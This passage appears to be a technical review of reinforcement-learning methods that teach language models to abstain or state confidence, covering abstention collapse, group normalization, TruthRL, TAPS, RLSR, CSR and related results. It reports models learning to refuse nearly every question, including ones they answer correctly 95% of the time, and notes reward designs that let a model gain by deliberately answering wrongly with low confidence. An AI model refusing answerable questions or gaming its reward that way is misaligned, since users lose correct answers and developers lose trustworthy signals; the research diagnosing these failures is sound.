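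### How hard questions stop a model from answering easy ones

Che and colleagues explain the collapse by treating abstention as a choice the model makes before writing an answer. The model answers with probability $s$ and refuses otherwise. Let $m = p - L(1-p) = (1+L)p - L$ be the average reward for answering.

1. The expected reward on the question is $s\,m$, because refusing earns nothing.
2. Training changes $s$ through a logit $v$, where $s = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. As with a rarely used confidence value, a rare choice gets only a small update: the reward changes $v$ at a rate of $s(1-s)\,m$.
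3. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. It is usually a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. For the choice between answering and refusing, the derivative of this divergence is $s(1-s)(v-v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the original logit.
4. The total force on $v$ is therefore

$$s(1-s)\,\bigl[m - \beta(v - v_0)\bigr].$$

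The factor $s(1-s)$ is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering gets little reward signal from answers. The same factor weakens the KL penalty's pull towards the model's original behaviour, because the penalty is an average over the model's own choices and the model now rarely chooses to answer.

Fading forces alone don't cause a collapse. If every question had its own logit, the force would still push that logit up on questions the model can solve, and the answer rate would end up close to the one the threshold rule gives. But a model computes its logits from shared weights, so hard questions can lower the answer rate on easy ones.

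Suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard and 20% are easy, and that the model has a 25% chance of answering a hard question correctly and a 95% chance for an easy one. With $L = 4.5$, answering earns an average of −3.125 on hard questions and +0.725 on easy ones, or −2.355 overall. If the model starts by answering everything, training pushes the shared part of the logit down strongly. By the time the model could learn to treat the two kinds of question differently, $s(1-s)$ may already be tiny for both.

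In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below $L/(1+L)$.
- All questions share a readout of the model's confidence, and its range is bounded.
- Abstaining is a separate action during training.

The first condition may be common on difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues point to a public leaderboard that scores models with $L = 1$. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 frontier models scored above zero. If a model declines questions below a sharp confidence threshold and its score is negative, this training would at first push it towards refusal.

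### Why the reward curve looks healthy

In the example, a model earns −2.355 per question if it answers everything, 0 if it refuses everything, and 0.145 if it follows the best policy, which is to answer only the easy questions. Refusing everything therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement over answering everything, and a developer who watches only the average reward sees it rise and level off as it would in a successful run. Che and colleagues prove that the gap between the reward and zero shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. A developer could detect the problem by tracking the share of questions the model answers, especially among those it can solve.

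The KL penalty is also too small to prevent total refusal. If the original model answers 88% of questions, a model that refuses all of them has a KL divergence from it of $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. Even with a fairly high weight of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.11, while the model gains about 2.1 points per question by refusing. A bonus for varied outputs doesn't help either, because its gradient also shrinks with $s$. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the original model's choices, would keep pulling the answer rate up, but developers don't normally use it for this kind of training.

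The model can eventually recover. As long as it still answers occasionally, training slowly shifts those answers towards easier questions, until answering gets more reward on average than abstaining. But if the readout is bounded, the time this takes grows exponentially with how far the readout must separate easy from hard questions, so training can easily end before the model recovers.

### How group normalization changes the threshold

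Standard GRPO adds a separate problem when it divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group. Suppose that a model almost always refuses, and that in a group of eight rollouts it answers once. If the answer is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. Their mean is 1/8 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, so the answer's advantage is

$$\frac{1 - 1/8}{\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65.$$

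If the answer is wrong and loses 4.5 points, the same calculation gives −2.65, so the division has removed the effect of the penalty's size. The average push towards answering is proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so training uses a threshold of 0.5 instead of the 0.82 the developer set.

The effect appears when the model answers less often than about once per group. For example, when $L = 4.5$, answering a question with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average, yet training increases the answer rate. If the model answers much more often than once per group, the original threshold applies and training reduces the answer rate again. On questions with a 50% to 82% chance of a right answer, the model can therefore settle at an answer rate of roughly one divided by the group size, a rate that doesn't depend on the penalty for an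 error. On questions below 50%, the model still learns to abstain.

Che and colleagues confirmed this on a small answer-or-refuse component attached to a frozen language model. At low answer rates, the updates did not depend on $L$. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Damani and colleagues did for RLCR, avoids the changed threshold but does not prevent the collapse.

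Dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose rewards are all the same, doesn't prevent a model from learning to abstain on nearly everything. When the model answers only one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so training has to generate many more responses to replace them. Che and colleagues prove that the expected gradient from the reward, per response generated, is the same as without the filter.

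### The collapse in language models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with $L = 4.5$ and three random seeds. Four fifths of the training questions were ones it got right about 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin with one of two words, one meaning "answer" and the other "refuse", so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out group normalization as the cause.

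The researchers then tested 500 held-out questions that the model could answer with high accuracy. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. They sampled 256 forced answers per question at several checkpoints. For 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 questions in the three runs, they could be confident that accuracy was above the 0.82 threshold at every one of these checkpoints.

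A paired control showed that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed that signal but kept the KL penalty and the random draws the same, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 in every run. In the collapsed models, the reward gradient was zero and the KL gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$, while the control's reward gradient was 108.

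A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also recovered. This model did not begin overconfident, since it answered only about half of the questions it could solve when it was allowed to abstain. Its answer rate on those questions still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near one in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps. It began answering again between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model still left many solvable questions unanswered. The paired control reached 0.93 within ten steps and never dipped.

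Grading errors did not cause this result, although they made the training conditions harsher. A manual check of 3,600 answers found that the grader had rejected many correct answers and accepted almost no wrong ones. True accuracy on the hard questions was about 30% to 35%, compared with the measured 23%. That is still far below the 82% threshold, but a strict grader lowers average measured accuracy and could push a more balanced set of questions below it.

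The proof assumes that the parameters for deciding whether to answer are separate from those for writing the answer, so it does not cover ordinary transformers, which use the same weights for both. It also simplifies by assuming a bounded readout, and Che and colleagues show that models with an unbounded one can escape the collapse much sooner. The experiments show that the collapse can happen in ordinary transformers, but they tested only one family of models on short factual questions, with a training set chosen to satisfy the first condition. Nobody has tested the theory on models that can refuse in their own words at any point in a response.

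### Similar collapses under other rewards

Two other teams encountered excessive refusal without Che and colleagues' two-word choice. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with $L = 1$ and found an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contained wrong answers and refusals but no right answers. Refusing always had the advantage in these groups, which outnumbered the groups containing both a right answer and a refusal. After training on Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B refused 83.0% of test questions and got 11.9% right. It got 23.0% right before this training, and 37.0% when trained on correctness alone.

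Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained an agent that searches Wikipedia before it answers. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing, and a refusal earned a small fixed reward. With a refusal reward of 0.05, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%. The agent instead refused 99.9% of questions, although it got 49.3% right when refusals earned nothing. This happened only when training began without examples of successful searches. An agent first trained on 5,000 such examples refused only 23.9% of questions, even with a refusal reward of 0.2.

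Group normalization probably contributed to the agent's collapse. If a group contains four refusals and four wrong answers, the refusals get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers get −1, whether the gap between their rewards is 0.05 or 0.5. An untrained search agent will produce many groups without a right answer, so even a tiny reward for refusing can have a large effect. A KL penalty can't explain the collapse, because this training did not use one.

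The same arithmetic may explain a sudden change that Zhang and colleagues found when they trained models with +1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones and varying rewards for abstaining. When abstaining also earned −1, models answered nearly everything. When it earned −0.9, the share of questions they answered fell abruptly, although the ideal policy would abstain only when the chance of being right was below 5%. Further increases made little difference. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the ideal thresholds are 25%, 50% and 75%, but the trained Qwen2.5-7B models answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of trivia questions. Developers therefore can't rely on this reward to control how cautious a model is.

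### Scores that hide excessive abstention

Zhang and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

| Score | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Right answers, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 99% | 90% |
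| Right minus wrong, share of all questions | 4.9% | 64% |

The first model looks far better than the second on wrong answers and on accuracy when it answers, but far worse on the other two scores. We can't tell from any of these scores which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

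Each score over all questions assigns a value to abstaining. Overall accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, the rate of wrong answers treats it like a right one, and the difference between right and wrong answers puts it halfway between the two. A model that withheld answers at random would lower its rate of wrong answers without showing any skill in choosing which questions to answer. For a particular user, the penalty for a wrong answer can determine which model is preferable as it stands. The cautious model scores higher only if a wrong answer loses more than about 8.4 points, and even then the user might do better with a stricter threshold on the other model.

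### Comparing models at the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at the same coverage, which they call matched coverage. A model trained to abstain gives one point on the risk-coverage plot, while a model that always answers and has a separate confidence score gives a curve. The evaluator sets a threshold on that score so that both models answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

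A lower error rate at the same coverage can come from better answers or better choices about which answers to withhold. Suppose both systems start from the same model, whose error rate is $r_0$ when it answers everything. At coverage $c$, the remaining risk is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ measures answering ability. It is the number of wrong answers that became right, minus the number of right answers that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. The formula follows from counting errors. The final number of errors is the original number, minus the net number corrected and the number withheld. Dividing this by the number of questions answered gives the risk.

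They used this to study TruthRL, which trains a model with +1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones and 0 for abstaining. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way answered 72.7% and got 16.2% of those wrong. The original model reached a risk of 22.1% at the same coverage with semantic entropy, a confidence score based on how much ten sampled answers disagree in meaning. Its error rate without abstention was 39.8%, so $r_0/c$ is 54.7%:

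| | TruthRL | Original model with semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| $r_0/c$ | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Minus answering gain | 6.1 | 0 |
| Minus gain from withheld errors | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| Risk, % | 16.2 | 22.1 |

The two systems were about equally good at choosing what to withhold, but TruthRL had a lower risk because its answers were better. This pattern held on average over three models and three datasets. The original model would have got 84.29% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong. The equivalent figure was 84.64% when semantic entropy was used to choose which questions to withhold, but only 59.47% with a weaker score, the average probability of the answer's words. TruthRL's answering gain averaged 5.07 percentage points. Comparing TruthRL with a weak confidence score would have made it look as if much of the improvement came from learned abstention.

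If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer can train for correctness and keep the abstention decision outside the model. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained each model on correctness alone, then fitted a probe to estimate confidence. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. They compared TAPS with three other methods: TruthRL; R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say whether it is sure; and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. The table gives mean risk at each method's coverage.

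| Coverage set by | Trained abstention | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL | 26.93% | 31.46% | 26.04% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Even without further training, the original model and a probe did better than R-Tuning and UCPO. The results against TruthRL were much closer. Across three versions of TruthRL with different abstention rewards, TAPS had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. The advantage came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where its risk was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher on average. A clearer benefit of TAPS is that users can change the threshold without retraining.

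Training for correctness sometimes damaged the model's confidence signals, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, so developers should fit the probe after that training. They could also add a probe to a TruthRL model, but the probe can only withhold more answers, not recover answers to questions the model has already declined. In the researchers' tests, this combination sometimes outperformed TAPS at low coverage but usually did worse near TruthRL's own coverage.

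### What trained abstention gains

Trained abstention can still be a large improvement on a model that always guesses. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help it answer:

| Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
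| Trained on correctness only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

TruthRL more than halved the wrong answers and also raised the number of right ones, so it did not simply teach the model to abstain. Compared with correctness training, it produced 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers but 20.1 percentage points fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a user would prefer TruthRL whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.18 points. When in use, the model can also respond "I don't know" without a separate confidence score.

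A high abstention rate does not always signal a collapse. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL's Qwen2.5-7B declined 91% of the questions in MuSiQue, which require linking several facts. A model trained for correctness answered only 13.2% of those questions correctly, so with a threshold of 50%, most of the refusals were probably justified.

Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL avoided the collapse. It used $L = 1$, so group normalization left the threshold at 0.5, and documents or a well-chosen training set may have kept average accuracy high enough to prevent collapse. The second reason doesn't fully account for the results. Without documents, Llama got 40.1% of CRAG questions right before training, yet it answered 55% of them after TruthRL. If the training questions were similarly hard, the model met the first condition for collapse but did not collapse.

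Small differences in training may greatly change how often a model abstains. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward. Gao and colleagues' model answered 17% of the test questions, while Zhang and colleagues' model answered 51%. The two groups used different prompts and training data, among other differences, and neither study isolates the cause.

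### Rewards that adapt to the question

Several methods try to reward abstention only when it is justified. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a question's difficulty from its group of rollouts. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are right. This term ranges from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

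They adjust the advantage after normalization because a higher reward for abstaining on hard questions would also raise the group's mean reward, which would weaken the credit for the rare right answers. When they tested changing the reward directly, accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with TruthRL.

TIAR's gains were small. It improved the F1 score for abstention on 17 of 31 datasets. This score combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of questions warranting abstention on which the model abstained. Average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL. Each result came from one training run, and a weaker adjustment of 0.3 gave worse results than no adjustment. The method also doesn't address the abstention trap. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, $\hat p = 0$ and TIAR favours refusing even more strongly. It changes nothing when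 every rollout is a refusal.

Gao and colleagues instead give abstaining +1 when a group of attempts at a question contains no right answer and −1 when it contains at least one. They first train with an ordinary correctness reward on some questions, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. On Natural Questions, their Llama model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under TruthRL's reward. It therefore scored higher even by TruthRL's reward, at 26.0 against 23.4. Accuracy on answered questions was somewhat lower, at 72% against 75%. One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows something. If the model gets a question right 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts will contain a right answer 57% of the time, and then only guessing can earn points.

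Zhang, Fan and colleagues propose AWA-RL, a method for search agents that adjusts the reward for refusing according to how hard the question is and how often the agent refuses. Before training, they estimate the chance $p$ that a version of the agent without abstention solves each question. The basic reward for refusing is $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. During training, this reward falls if the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch and rises if it refuses less. Since a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, answering has the higher expected reward when $p > 1 - p^{\gamma}$. The threshold is 50% for $\gamma = 1$, 38% for $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 25% for $\gamma = 0.2$, before any adjustment for the batch.

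Without practice examples, the agent refused nearly every question under a fixed reward of 0.05, but with the adjustment at $\gamma = 0.2$ it refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right. With practice examples, $\gamma = 0.2$ raised accuracy on answered questions from 55.9% to 66.2% but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 55.2% to 52.9%.

But fixed rewards also worked fairly well after practice, as a comparison at similar refusal rates shows:

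| Reward for refusing, after practice examples | Refused | Right, all questions | Right, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.25 | 22.5% | 50.9% | 66.4% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 33.8% | 46.9% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.5 | 30.6% | 48.4% | 69.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 42.1% | 43.8% | 75.0% |
| AWA-RL, courage 1 | 38.3% | 45.8% | 73.8% |

AWA-RL was better at the lowest refusal rate, but the differences were small. It seems to stabilise training more than it improves the choice of what to refuse. The developers tested it on one model, and changing the courage setting requires another training run.

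### Reporting confidence first and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence $c$, and the system withholds answers below a threshold only when people use it. With the correctness label $z$, their reward is

$$\alpha z + 1 - (c-z)^2.$$

The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence $c$ is $2(p-c)$, which moves $c$ towards $p$. It has no $s(1-s)$ factor because the model has no option to abstain, so the training signal does not fade as confidence falls. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward equals RLCR's plus a constant. Che and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1 because below 1 the model can gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. At exactly 1, the incentive to improve an answer disappears as $p$ and $c$ approach zero.

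In a simulation with $L = 4.5$ and a good confidence signal, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions and earned 0.199 points per question. With the compulsory report, the policy answered 44.2% and earned 0.194 points, while the model that learned to abstain answered none.

The language-model results are less decisive because they don't establish that the reports separated right answers from wrong ones. With the same mixture of easy and hard questions as before and $\alpha = 2$, the method avoided the collapse in the 1.5B model. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. But if the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same questions, always reporting the final base rate would have scored about 0.216, slightly better than the trained report. In the single 7B run, accuracy reached 94.2% and the Brier score was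 0.052, against 0.055 for always reporting the base rate.

The confidence in these runs also came from a small component that read the model's internal state after the question, rather than from a number the model wrote. The component could therefore estimate how hard a question was, but not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The probe in TAPS reads the model's state after the answer, so in principle it can make that distinction. Both approaches let the user set the threshold, which helps only if the confidence is informative.

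## Rewards that pay for separating right answers from wrong ones

RLCR compares each stated confidence with the label of the same answer, so a model can earn much of the reward by learning how often it is right overall. RLSR and ORCE instead rank different answers against each other, CSR measures how much several answers to one question agree, and RLCM compares stages within a single response. C3RL also uses the model's earlier results on the same question. These comparisons can more directly encourage a model to separate right answers from wrong ones, but a correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct probabilities.

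### How RLSR ranks a whole batch

Luo and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning for selection reward, or RLSR. It turns AURC into a reward by giving each answer a weight that depends on its confidence rank. Rank the $N$ answers from least confident ($r = 1$) to most confident ($r = N$). The weight of the answer at rank $r$ is

$$\alpha_r = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-r+1},$$

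and AURC is the sum of the wrong answers' weights, divided by $N$.

AURC on its own makes a poor reward because it only penalises errors, so a right answer gets zero whether the model's confidence was high or low. Ranking an answer lower could also reduce its expected penalty whenever it might be wrong, so training would push confidence down everywhere. Luo and colleagues therefore use a signed reward, $+\alpha_r$ for a right answer and $-\alpha_r$ for a wrong one. The weights $\alpha_r$ always average 1, so the mean reward over a batch is $1 - 2 \times \text{AURC}$. For a fixed set of answers, the ranking with the highest total reward is still the one with the lowest AURC.

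In a batch of four, the weights are 0.25, 0.583, 1.083 and 2.083:

| Answer | Confidence | Weight | Reward | Reward if all four confidences are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 2.083 | +2.083 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 1.083 | −1.083 | −1 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.583 | +0.583 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.333. If the two middle answers swapped confidences, both right answers would outrank both wrong ones and the mean would rise to 0.583.

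The last column shows what happens with ties. Tied answers share the average of their weights, so a model that gives every answer the same confidence gets +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, whatever that confidence is. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, "always 100%" and "always 60%" both get 0.20 per answer, while the informed reports get about 0.62. Under RLCR, most of the improvement in reward from "always 100%" to the informed reports comes from just switching to "always 60%".

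A small difference in confidence is enough to break a tie. Suppose all four answers have a confidence of 0.95 and a wrong one drops to 0.94. Its RLSR reward improves from −1 to −0.25, whereas its Brier penalty falls by only 0.019. This sensitivity could help with models that start out with a narrow range of high confidences, but it also gives full weight to meaningless differences. If every rollout has exactly the same confidence, there are still no differences to compare. Wang and colleagues designed CalibSFT to address this problem.

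A ranking over four answers says little about the order across a whole dataset, so Luo and colleagues pool many rollouts. At each training step:

1. The program draws 48 questions and samples 32 rollouts for each.
2. It ranks all 1,536 rollouts by stated confidence and assigns the weights, which run from about 0.0007 to 7.9.
3. It gives each rollout its weight as a reward, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong.
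4. It subtracts the mean reward of the 32 rollouts for the same question, as GRPO normally does. The main runs leave out the division by the standard deviation.

The weights come from the whole batch, but the final comparison is only among answers to the same question. The model can still learn differences between questions. If all 32 answers to an easy question are right, the more confident ones get larger rewards, and training raises confidence on that question, whereas if all 32 are wrong, training lowers it. An ordinary correctness reward gives no signal in either case.

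The weights leave little incentive to improve answers at the bottom of the ranking. For the least confident of 1,536 rollouts, being right instead of wrong adds only about 0.001 to the reward. But being right never lowers an answer's reward at a given rank, so RLSR is not a hackable reward.

### Whether a 90% answer still ranks above a 60% answer

Consider one response with probability $p$ of being right. At a given weight, its expected reward is

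$$p\,\alpha_r - (1-p)\,\alpha_r = (2p-1)\,\alpha_r.$$

This grows with the weight whenever $p$ is above one half, so a response with a 60% chance of being right gains from ranking higher, just as one with a 90% chance does.

For the batch as a whole, the order still matters. Suppose these two responses compete for the weights 2.083 and 1.083. With the 90% response on top, their expected total is 0.8 × 2.083 + 0.2 × 1.083 = 1.88. With the 60% response on top, it is 1.28. More generally, if response $i$ moves past response $j$ and the gap between their weights is $g$, the expected total changes by

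$$(2p_i - 1)g - (2p_j - 1)g = 2(p_i - p_j)\,g.$$

The total is highest when the model ranks every answer by its true chance of being right.

But a training update uses the response's own reward, which changes by $(2p_i-1)g$, rather than the change in the batch's total. When the 60% response overtakes the 90% one, the batch's total reward falls by 0.6, but the 60% response's own reward rises by 0.2. The update therefore compares $p_i$ with one half instead of with $p_j$. Subtracting the question's mean reward doesn't supply the missing $p_j$ term.

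If training continued until no change in confidence could increase the reward, every answer with more than a 50% chance of being right would get the highest confidence, and every answer with less would get the lowest. The model would still separate likely answers from unlikely ones, but it would no longer rank a 90% answer above a 60% one. The ranking can survive during training because the upward push on confidence is proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. The push is 0.8 for the 90% answer and 0.2 for the 60% one, so confidence in the 90% answer tends to rise faster. Longer training could make the ranking coarser, so a developer who uses RLSR should watch how many answers reach the highest confidence.

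Luo and colleagues' runs had not reached that extreme. When they tested a trained model on medical questions, only 3.0% of its answers had a confidence of 1.0.

A reward based on pairs could avoid the problem. Suppose a response earns a point for being right and ranking above a wrong one, and loses a point for being wrong and ranking above a right one. For response $i$, the expected gain from outranking $j$ is

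$$p_i(1-p_j) - (1-p_i)p_j = p_i - p_j.$$

The 60% response now loses 0.3 by ranking above the 90% one, so its own incentive agrees with the batch's.

### RLSR's results against RLCR

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both rewards, once on the modified HotpotQA questions that Damani and colleagues used, in which some supporting paragraphs are missing, and once on mathematics problems from BigMath. They tested each model on similar questions and on other kinds:

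| Training set, test questions | AURC, RLCR | AURC, RLSR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, similar | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, other | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| BigMath, similar | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| BigMath, other | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

In all four cases, RLSR ranked its answers better than RLCR did but was worse calibrated. The contrast is sharpest on the modified HotpotQA questions, where RLCR's ECE was only 0.03. RLCR got 48.0% of its most confident tenth of answers right, 46.4% of its most confident quarter and 47.2% of its most confident half, so high confidence hardly helped a user choose among its answers. For RLSR, the figures were 76.0%, 68.0% and 55.2%.

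However, their RLCR model was weaker than the original. On the standard version of HotpotQA, where no supporting paragraphs are missing, only 53.6% of the half of its answers it was most confident in were right. Damani and colleagues' model got 62.1% of all its answers right on a version of the dataset. Both rewards were tested with the same training settings, so the comparison between them is fair for that setup, but it may understate what RLCR can do.

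They don't report AUROC, and AURC also depends on accuracy. To reduce that problem, they looked at questions that all the trained models got right or all got wrong. RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 on the right answers and 0.39 on the wrong ones, while RLSR's was 0.89 and 0.52. Together with the risk-coverage results, this is good evidence that RLSR discriminates better, although a wider gap can come partly from using a wider range of confidence values.

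The size of the advantage is less certain. In five repeats of the HotpotQA comparison with randomly sampled answers, RLSR's lead on similar questions shrank from 0.07 to 0.03, but was still larger than the variation between repeats. The lead also depended on the grader. On four datasets graded by a language model, it was 0.04 with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, 0.02 with Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b.

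In a test meant to resemble medical use, the researchers chose thresholds to reach 75% accuracy on one set of questions and applied them to 1,273 new ones. RLSR answered 3.0% of the new questions (about 38) and got 78.9% of those right. RLCR answered 1.4% (about 18) and got 72.2% right, which missed the target. If one more of RLCR's answers had been right, its accuracy would have been above 75%.

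RLSR also seems sensitive to the number of questions in each batch. When batches had 32 questions instead of 48, AURC on the other kinds of questions rose from 0.41 to 0.47, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.46. Nearly all of the increase came from two mathematics sets. Luo and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some mathematics because smaller batches meant more training steps. Halving the number of rollouts per question did little harm.

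A developer who can sample several answers per question may not need a ranking reward. Luo and colleagues also measured confidence by how many of eight sampled answers agreed. With this measure, a model trained only on correctness had an AURC of 0.37 on HotpotQA, better than the 0.44 RLSR got with stated confidence. Adding RLSR improved the AURC only to 0.35.

### Ranking by an estimated chance of being right

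Rewards for the order of confidences are not new. *When to Trust LLMs* (2024) combined a reward for response quality with one for giving higher confidence to higher-quality responses. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, apply a similar idea to the chance that an answer is right. Their method has three stages:

1. The model writes an answer, which then stays fixed.
2. The training program estimates the answer's chance of being right from several of the model's completions.
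3. The model states its confidence in the fixed answer, and a ranking reward encourages higher confidence for responses with a higher estimated chance.

If $\hat p_i$ is the estimated chance for response $i$, the order they want is

$$\hat p_i > \hat p_j \;\Rightarrow\; c_i > c_j.$$

An estimate of the chance that an answer is right can distinguish 60% from 90% even when both answers are right and so get the same correctness label. Fixing the answer first also keeps confidence training from directly changing how the model answers. Li and colleagues report better calibration and better prediction of errors on reasoning and knowledge questions, with accuracy largely preserved.

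The ranking depends on how accurate the estimates are. For example, if a program grades ten completions for each of two questions, one with a 60% success rate and the other with 70%, it will rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. More samples would reduce these errors, but training would take more compute.

### Rewarding agreement among right answers

Calibration with semantic reward (CSR), a method from Yu and colleagues, trains a model so that its right answers to a question agree with one another and its wrong answers don't. A separate program can then use agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence, so CSR doesn't ask the model to state its confidence.

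Let $Q$ be 1 if a rollout is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat a$ be the share of the other rollouts for the same question that have the same meaning. The reward is

$$Q + \lambda\,\bigl[Q\,\hat a + (1-Q)(1-\hat a)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. It can't replace the correctness reward, because a model that gave eight different wrong answers would get the maximum from it. Yu and colleagues therefore start with a low $\lambda$ and raise it above 1 during training.

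A high $\lambda$ also risks rewarding wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose one of eight answers is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways. The right answer agrees with none of the others, so it earns 1, while each wrong answer earns $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1.5, training makes the right answer less likely. This may be one reason CSR was less accurate than correctness training on HotpotQA for all three models (27.0% against 30.8% for Llama, for example), though the results don't isolate the cause.

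Yu and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions with eight rollouts each, then tested on HotpotQA and three other sets of questions. They calculated confidence for CSR and the untrained models from semantic entropy, and used stated confidence for RLCR. These are averages over the four sets:

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CSR | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
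| Llama | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.199 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.805 |

CSR clearly beat RLCR on both measures, but part of its advantage came from using agreement instead of stated confidence. Even the untrained models had a higher AUROC than RLCR. CSR's improvement of 0.06 to 0.09 over the untrained models is a better estimate of the effect of its reward.

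Semantic entropy takes extra compute each time it is used, because the system has to sample several answers to measure agreement. It also gives only one confidence score per question, so it can identify questions the model is likely to get wrong but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### C3RL and a model's earlier results

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, were concerned that a calibration reward could teach a model to give wrong answers with low confidence. When they tested SaySelf, an older method, with a reward containing only the Brier score, Llama-3.2-3B reached the lowest average ECE of any method, 0.081, but its accuracy fell from 43.9% before training to 23.3%.

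Their own method, C3RL, adds together three rewards:

- A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
- The model states its confidence from 1 to 10. It earns $\beta$ if it is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or below, and loses $\beta$ otherwise.
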